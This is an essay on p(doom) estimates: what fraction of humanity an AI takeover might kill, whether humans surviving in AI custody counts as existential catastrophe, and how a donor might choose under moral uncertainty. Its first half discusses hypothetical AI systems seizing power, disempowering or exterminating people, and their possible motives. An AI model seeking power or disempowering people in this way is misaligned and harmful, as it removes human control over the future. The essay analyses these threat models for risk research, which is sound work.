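The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the step from losing control to existential catastrophe explicit in his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the risk by 2070 as a chain of six claims, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. People can feasibly and affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation (65%).
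2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The first five steps multiply to about 5.4%, and the sixth, a 95% chance that the takeover would be an existential catastrophe, brings the total to about 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The fifth step can be true without anyone dying, so human survival under AI control counts as a bad outcome unless it falls within the 5% of cases that the sixth step excludes. He defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic fall in the value of the courses that human civilisation could realistically take,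 and 95% is a natural answer for someone who measures that value impersonally. Because the sixth step is separate, readers with other views can substitute their own number. Someone who thought a takeover catastrophic only if it killed most people, and gave that a 50% chance, would get 2.7% overall.

In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published separate estimates of the chances that humans lose control, die or have a bad future. "Powerful AI" in the table means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

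| Event | Christiano's probability in 2023 | Does custody that spares everyone count? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 22% | yes |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | no |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | yes |

The 20% for mass death is the sum of 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, the same 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a dystopia that humans create themselves. A journalist could fairly have reported either 20% or 46% as Christiano's p(doom). His figures also imply that if AI systems take over, the chance that most people die is about one half.

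In his most recent statement, in September 2026, he said that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Loss of control could include custody, unlike the extinction that other researchers warned about the same week.

### How many people a takeover would kill

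Estimating deaths from the chance of an AI takeover requires assumptions about what the AI systems would do afterward. Ryan Greenblatt guesses in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research that a takeover has about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about 50% of living people in expectation. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he reached the numbers.

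Most of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because another powerful party, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He puts perhaps a 20% chance on a small motive not being enough, for example because the systems are impatient or competing with one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then allows for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and for systems that don't want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 15% chance that expansion kills everyone and a further 10% chance that it kills a large fraction of people. Expected deaths from expansion are about 30%.

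The systems might also actively want to kill people, which he thinks adds about 4% to the chance of extinction. Killing people might also help them seize or keep power. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Together, these causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

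The most important figure is the 85% chance that the systems care even slightly about people. One reader who commented on the notes would put it at no more than 10% to 15%, partly because training that instilled real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. At 15%, the chance that a small motive exists and suffices falls from about 70% to 12%, and extinction becomes by far the most likely result.

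John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives three probabilities for the arrival of superintelligence:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny fraction of people surviving in zoo-like conditions
- 8% for an outcome that kills between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for an outcome that kills fewer than 1%

He argues that people would resist if they saw the oceans about to boil, so the systems would have to either exterminate them or lose. Defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to hold up until they fail all at once. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak in one respect, because AI systems powerful enough to disarm humanity could choose to stop there, whereas nobody chooses how many people an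 accident kills.

Almost any theory would allow extinction to be grouped with a human zoo here, so the grouping need not reflect impersonal values. If AI systems killed all but a million people, a presentist who counts life-years would also regard the outcome as very close to extinction. The theories disagree about custody that spares everyone, which Levin's numbers barely cover. He estimates that a takeover would kill around 89% of people in expectation. That figure follows if the 29% and the 8% together make up all takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the second group. A takeover that killed nobody would then fall in the 63%, alongside futures in which humans stay in control, and his calculation would not count it as a takeover.

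### Converting one estimate into another

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, and Greenblatt is right that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill half of humanity in expectation. The chance of extinction is then 5%, and expected deaths are 10% of humanity, or 800 million people. The chance of an existential catastrophe is close to 20% on the usual definition, because a takeover with survivors would still destroy most of humanity's potential. (Carlsmith's 95% chance that a takeover would be catastrophic in this sense would make it 19%.) Someone with these beliefs could truthfully give the risk as 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on which of these they meant.

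The value at risk depends on the theory. The table shows the expected loss as a fraction of the loss from extinction. It assumes that the human-controlled future would happen without a takeover, and that any survivors live in custody as in the shared case.

| Theory | Expected loss from a 20% chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Total view | 20% |
| Average view, human lives only | 12.5% |
| Presentism, 40 years left in custody or under human control | 10% |
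| Presentism, 40 years in custody and 1,400 under human control | 19.7% |

For a presentist who expects no difference in lifespans, the expected loss equals the expected number of deaths. A presentist who expects human control to bring very long lives gets almost the same figure as someone with the total view, so treating the whole 20% as the risk doesn't prove that a person cares about future generations.

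Under Greenblatt's ratio, a 10% chance of extinction implies a 40% chance of takeover. Under the same ratio, the AI Impacts median of 10% would imply only a 2.5% chance of extinction if respondents counted every takeover and no other disaster. The choice of event matters much less under Levin's figures, where a 20% chance of takeover implies about a 16% chance of extinction or a human zoo, and expected deaths of about 18% of the population.

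### Doom and existential catastrophe

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, argued that a 20% chance of doom is compatible with a 90% to 98% chance of existential catastrophe. Someone might expect AI systems to leave humanity the Solar System and keep the other reachable galaxies, which he numbers at 4 billion. Many people would not call that doom, but it fits Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe because humanity permanently loses most of what it could have had. If doom means extinction, these figures imply a 70% to 78% chance that humanity survives but does not have control.

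Nesov suspects that this ambiguity lets people defend a low probability of doom in public while expecting humans to lose almost all of their future. He cites Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put "x-risk" at between 0 and 10%. That estimate would be unusual for x-risk in Bostrom's sense but more common for extinction.

Nesov is extreme in being nearly certain that humans will lose control, but extinction would account for only 20% to 22% of all existential catastrophes on these estimates, not far from Greenblatt's 25%. A person with Nesov's beliefs would expect to lose 90% or more of the future's value on the total view, but only 20% on a presentist view with equal lifespans.

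Some readers objected to grouping the two outcomes. One thought it absurd to group the loss of galaxies that nobody now has or counts on with the violent death of everyone alive. Nesov answered that humans can count on much of the reachable universe, because they know of no rival for it, and that there is no objective reason to give it up. The objection seems right about what most people fear. Nesov's reply seems right about what they could lose, but it does not show that the two losses are similarly bad.

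Another reader doubted that the middle outcome was likely, saying that AI systems that escaped control, took most of the universe and still respected human boundaries would be threading "an incredibly fine needle". Nesov replied that keeping humans alive takes very few resources while sharing the universe takes a great many, so AI systems with even slight concern for people could let them survive without power. He added that a term's meaning shouldn't depend on how likely its user thinks each outcome is. This is a good reason to give each outcome its own probability, whoever is right about the odds.

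Another objection was that AI systems count as part of humanity on Bostrom's definition, so leaving humans one star need not be a catastrophe if the systems did something worthwhile with the other galaxies. The objector thought that systems willing to spare the Solar System would probably share some human values, and so might use the rest well. But small acts of restraint are limited evidence of shared values, since a system could leave people alone in return for a reward without caring about anyone's welfare.

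People who accept the definition still disagree about how large the loss has to be. One reader usually counted a future as a catastrophe only if it lost more than 99.999% of its potential, but suggested a fixed standard instead. Under that standard, a future is bad if it contains no more than a thousand times the value of the happiest billion lives in 2024. If those lives average a welfare of 80, the limit is 8 × 10¹³ units. Custody in the shared case contains 6 × 10¹⁷ units of later welfare, thousands of times the limit, so it would not count as a catastrophe under the fixed standard, though it would under the percentage standard, at least on the total view.

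### What wording reveals about values

The table shows how each wording classifies an outcome in which AI controls humans but kills no one, and whether using that wording commits a person to a theory of value.

| Estimate | Does this custody count? | View of value implied |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: extinction or similar disempowerment | depends on the respondent | neither |
| Persuasion Tournament: fewer than 5,000 people left | no | neither |
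| Carlsmith: existential catastrophe | yes, in nearly all cases | leans impersonal |
| Christiano: takeover | yes | neither |
| Christiano: irreversibly damaged future | yes | leans impersonal |
| Greenblatt: extinction given takeover | no | neither |
| Greenblatt: share of living people killed | no | neither, but presentists can use it directly |
| Levin: extinction or a human zoo | no | neither |

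An estimate may leave out human survival under AI control simply because extinction is easier to check. Forecasters can more readily agree on whether people are dead than on whether survivors have permanently lost control. Researchers addressing the public may also talk about death because everyone understands it, even if they care just as much about later generations.

People with opposite theories can use the same wording. Bostrom's P(doom) counts only deaths, in a paper that deliberately considers only existing people. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's argument was also concerned with doom rather than existential risk, but because of a judgement about the value of the whole future. This person thought AI systems would probably look after the universe better than humans would.

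Greenblatt's comments show that an author's priorities may not depend much on the numbers he estimates. He counts deaths among people now living, which is what a presentist needs to know. But he says that on typical worldviews it shouldn't much change what people do whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of those now living, or whether it has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. One reason he gives is that the survivors would be disempowered and the long-run future would probably be much worse anyway. Levin agrees that the difference rarely matters for deciding what to do.

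On the total view they are right, since custody and extinction lose almost the same amount. For a presentist who assumes equal lifespans, a takeover that kills 90% of people is 3.6 times as bad as one that kills 25%, because expected deaths rise from 2 billion to 7.2 billion. Either number might be enough to justify trying to prevent a takeover. But a presentist choosing between a project to prevent takeovers and a project to make AI systems more likely to spare people would need to know which number was right. If takeovers killed 25% of people, preventing one would save 2 billion lives on average, and the second project could save no more than that. If they killed 90%, the second project would save 3.6 billion lives by halving the deaths.

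## Deciding when unsure which view is right

Human survival under AI control is better than extinction on both the total view and presentism. But whether to spend money on preventing an AI takeover or on making one less deadly depends on how much better survival is, and few people can be certain which view is right about that.

Suppose a donor can pay for only one of two equally expensive policies. A takeover has a 20% chance of happening and, as Greenblatt guesses, would kill half of humanity in expectation. Policy A lowers the chance of a takeover to 19%. Policy B doesn't change that chance but lowers the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover from a half to a quarter. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a takeover either kills everyone or leaves everyone in custody, and that the human-controlled future follows if there is no takeover.

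If extinction scores 0 and the human-controlled future scores 1, custody scores s, the recovered share. Policy A replaces a 1% chance of takeover with human control, and a takeover is worth s/2 on average. Policy B replaces a 5% chance of extinction with a 5% chance of custody. The gains are therefore

A: 0.01 × (1 − s/2)

B: 0.05 × s

| Theory | Recovered share | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
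| Total view | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Total view, if humans would never leave the Earth | 0.75 | 0.0063 | 0.0375 |
| Average view, human lives only | 0.50 | 0.0075 | 0.025 |
| Existing people's wants, all four kinds weighted equally | 0.63 | 0.0069 | 0.031 |
| Presentism, 40 years left either way | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

B is better on any theory with a share above about 0.18, and A is better below that. The second row shows that a factual question can matter as much as a moral one, since a person who holds the total view but expects humans to stay on Earth should choose B.

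### Following the most likely view

The simplest rule is to choose an option that is permissible according to the theory in which one has the highest credence, or degree of belief. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, someone with 40% credence in the total view, 35% in presentism and 25% in the average view should choose A, although she has 60% credence in theories that favour B.

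The choice under this rule also depends on how people divide up theories. A donor with 60% credence in presentism and 40% in the total view should choose B. But if she splits presentism into one version that counts years of life and another that counts satisfied wishes, with 30% credence in each, the total view becomes her favourite and she should choose A, even though her beliefs about the two policies haven't changed.

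A related rule, My Favourite Option, recommends whichever option is most likely to be permissible. It avoids the problem of dividing up theories, and it recommends B in both examples. But neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. If a person has 51% credence in a theory on which one option is slightly better and 49% in a theory on which that option is enormously worse, both rules recommend that option.

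### Weighing the stakes

People routinely take precautions against unlikely losses. A cyclist locks her bike even if the chance of theft on any given day is below 5%, because turning a key costs much less than losing a bike. Maximising expected choiceworthiness applies the same reasoning to moral theories. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If a person has credence pᵢ in theory i, and that theory gives an option a choiceworthiness of Cᵢ, she should choose the option with the highest value of

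p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ

The sum makes sense only if the theories measure choiceworthiness in the same units. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between four people at welfare 50 and sixteen people at 25. The first group is better by 25 on the average view, and the second is better by 200 on the total view, so at equal credence the sum seems to favor the second group. But multiplying all of the average view's values by a million doesn't change how that view ranks outcomes, and the sum then favors the first group. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and some think it has no solution.

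Presentism and the total view are easier to compare than most pairs of moral theories because they share an account of what is good for a person and differ only on which people count. Greaves and Ord suggest that a unit of welfare for someone already alive could therefore have the same value on both theories. They also describe two other approaches. One adjusts each theory's scale according to the pattern of its values. On the other, moral theories already share a universal scale, so two theories can have all the same rankings and ratios and still differ in how much is at stake.

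If both views measure welfare in the same unit, A is better than B by about 8 × 10²⁹ units on the total view, while B is better than A by about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ units on presentism. The donor should then choose A if her credence in the total view is above about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so almost anyone who gives that view any real credence would have to choose A.

### How the total view comes to dominate

Greaves and Ord show that this happens quite generally. They consider an action that slightly benefits present people but adds a small risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the action gets worse without limit on the total view. It may be better than not acting on the average, variable-value and person-affecting views they consider, but only by a limited amount. If the future population could be large enough, any credence above zero in the total view is therefore enough to count decisively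 against the action, whatever fixed scale one uses to compare the theories.

To test this with realistic numbers, they assume that seven billion people will be born per century for another million years, and that present people could each give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lifetimes, and the expected gain is 700 million lifetimes. On the total view, the net gain is therefore 99 times as large as the loss on a person-affecting view. A person should make the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

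Settling space would raise the stakes further. Suppose humans could live on 100,000 planets for 200,000 years, each planet with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If this required present people to accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century, the total view would favour settlement 100 million times as strongly as a person-affecting view would oppose it.

The theory that dominates may be a critical-level view. Someone with credence in several such views, including the total view, whose critical level is zero, should act as if she held one view with the average of their critical levels, weighted by her credence in each. In the shared case, A looks bad only if that average is above 80, the welfare of later lives under human control. If she divides her credence between the total view and a view with a critical level of 90, A looks bad only if she gives the second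 view more than eight ninths of it.

As a result, someone who divides her credence between the total and average views will tend to move towards the total view as the population grows. When deciding whether to add a life that is good but below average, she may follow the average view in a small population, but she will follow the total view in a large enough one. This is an odd result for people drawn to variable-value views, which move towards the average view as the population grows.

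### Whether this is fanatical

Critics call a rule fanatical if it lets tiny credences in high-stakes theories decide everything. Such a rule seems open to the trick in Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging, where an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you an enormous reward. If you give his story any credence at all, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

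Greaves and Ord think their realistic cases are more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even though the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1%. Because every rival theory has problems, they doubt that an honest enquirer should have less than about 1% credence in the total and critical-level views. They accept that someone could reasonably reject expected choiceworthiness because of their results, but that person would need another rule to replace it.

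MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss a more extreme version in *Moral Uncertainty*, where Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the rule seems to forbid the lie. In practice, he should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, and then the rule gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this problem is not specific to moral uncertainty, because infinite stakes also cause it when people are unsure of facts, such as whether there is a heaven.

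It seems reasonable for a donor with 10% credence in the total view to give heavy weight to its much larger stakes, since 10% is not a tiny probability. The comparison with the mugger fits a donor with one-in-a-billion credence better, because under the rule she should choose A just as firmly.

The case for A is also weaker when the views have no obvious common unit. MacAskill and colleagues compare the total and average views. If the two were set to agree about a world with only one person, far more would be at stake on the total view in nearly every real decision about population. Setting them to agree about changes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people would instead put far more at stake on the average view, and a donor with credence in both would choose B.

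### Giving each theory an equal say

Another approach is to rescale the theories so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which treats each theory's best option as equally good and each theory's worst option as equally bad. This gives the three outcomes the scale from 0 to 1 used above. If the donor has credence p in the total view and 1 − p in presentism with equal lifespans, A scores 0.01p + 0.005(1 − p) and B scores about 0.05(1 − p). B scores higher unless p is above about 82%.

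MacAskill and colleagues object that range normalisation favours theories that put nearly every option at one of two extremes. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad as that agony, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues would instead equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. The journal article *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also argues that this is the most plausible way to give theories an equal say.

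In the two-policy case, whether the donor equalises across outcomes or across her options matters more than whether she equalises range or variance.

| What the donor equalises | Credence in the total view above which A wins |
|---|---|
| Range across the three outcomes | 82% |
| Variance across the three outcomes, weighted equally | 82% |
| Variance across the three outcomes, weighted by their present probabilities | 86% |
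| Range across three choices (A, B or neither) | 47% |
| Variance across the same three choices | 49% |

Equalising the two views across outcomes gives presentism the advantage, because B achieves much more of what matters under presentism than A achieves of what matters under the total view. Equalising them across the choices instead removes most of this difference, so the donor's credences largely determine the answer. This second method also makes the answer depend on which other policies are on offer.

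Normalising is also hard to justify for presentism and the total view. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it only when there is no fact about how two theories compare. They point out that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that a theory on which little is at stake should be represented that way. If a year of life for someone now alive has the same value on both theories, they are already comparable and don't need normalising. A donor who still prefers B at 50% credence has to either deny that such a year has the same value on both or reject expected choiceworthiness.

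### When human control would bring longer lives

The theories no longer conflict if existing people would live for 1,400 more years under human control but only 40 in custody. The presentist's recovered share is then 2.9%. On presentism, A gains 0.0099 and B gains 0.0014, so both theories favour A and the donor's credences do not affect the choice.

A presentist might be unsure whether human control would extend people's lives. This is uncertainty about a fact, so she can count expected years without comparing theories. If people would live for 40 years in custody either way, B is worth 2 years to each person now alive. A is worth 13.8 years if human control would bring 1,400 years of life, but only 0.2 if it would bring 40. She should choose A if she thinks the longer lifespan has more than about a 13% chance. The larger stakes determine her choice here within a single theory, and few people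 would call that fanatical.

The conclusion reverses if people would also live long lives under AI control. If they would live for 1,400 years with or without it, B is worth 70 years to each person and A is worth 7.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom presents his presentist analysis as only part of a fuller view. In 2006, he first suggested that people imagine their moral theories as parties in a parliament. In the version Newberry and Ord develop, each theory sends delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an unpopular one cannot win by luck.

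A donor with 40% credence in the total view and 60% in presentism with equal lifespans would have 40 delegates for A and 60 for B. If she has to choose one policy or the other, the delegates have nothing to bargain over and B wins. But suppose she can divide the money, and that half the budget would achieve 70% of what the full budget would achieve for each policy.

| What happens | Gain on the total view | Gain on presentism |
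|---|---|---|
| The lottery the delegates expect | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| Half the money to each policy | 0.007 | 0.037 |

Both groups prefer the even split to the lottery, so they have reason to vote for it. Under expected choiceworthiness with range normalisation, however, spending everything on B still scores higher than the even split (0.030 versus 0.025).

Each theory's number of delegates depends only on credence, so a theory doesn't gain power by implying that everything is at stake. The parliament also needs no common unit of value. But if three equally likely theories rank three policies in different orders, the parliament may vote for the first policy over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that the voting rules are open to dispute, and that specifying them fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of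 government.

### Dividing the budget by bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each theory has a value uᵢ for an option and a value dᵢ for the disagreement point, which represents what happens if the theories fail to agree. The person chooses the option that maximises

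(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are her credences. Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option that gives either theory nothing scores zero. Changing the units in which one theory measures value makes no difference to which option wins.

Suppose each pound spent on a given policy achieves the same amount, and the donor gives a fraction x of her money to A. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result from any division of the money, the gain is 0.01x on the total view and 0.045(1 − x) on presentism. The product is highest when x equals her credence in the total view, so a donor with 40% credence gives 40% of her money to A. If the disagreement point is spending nothing, she gives A about 44%, because A also produces a small gain on presentism. It is unclear which disagreement point is right, because there is no real negotiation that could break down.

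*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, reports that philanthropists already use something like this approach to distribute billions of dollars. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes a version in which a person divides her resources among moral theories in proportion to her credence in each, and the theories can then bargain with one another.

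Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the formula does not quite capture why people like to split their donations. When each pound achieves the same amount, the formula ranks a 40:60 split between A and B equal to a lottery with a 40% chance of spending everything on A and a 60% chance of spending everything on B. Most people who want to split their donations would not be equally happy with the lottery.

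The answer can also change when a person considers several decisions together. In one example, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better, but giving the money to reducing extinction risk matters far more. Under commonsense morality, giving the money to homeless people is slightly better, but not killing matters far more. If she applies the bargaining approach to each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly ideal under both theories.

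Expected choiceworthiness does not have this problem when the theories treat the decisions as independent. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore tentatively preferred one version of it to bargaining, though they later called the question open. If the donor considers decisions together, they could give all of this budget to A in return for following presentism in another decision that matters more to people now alive.
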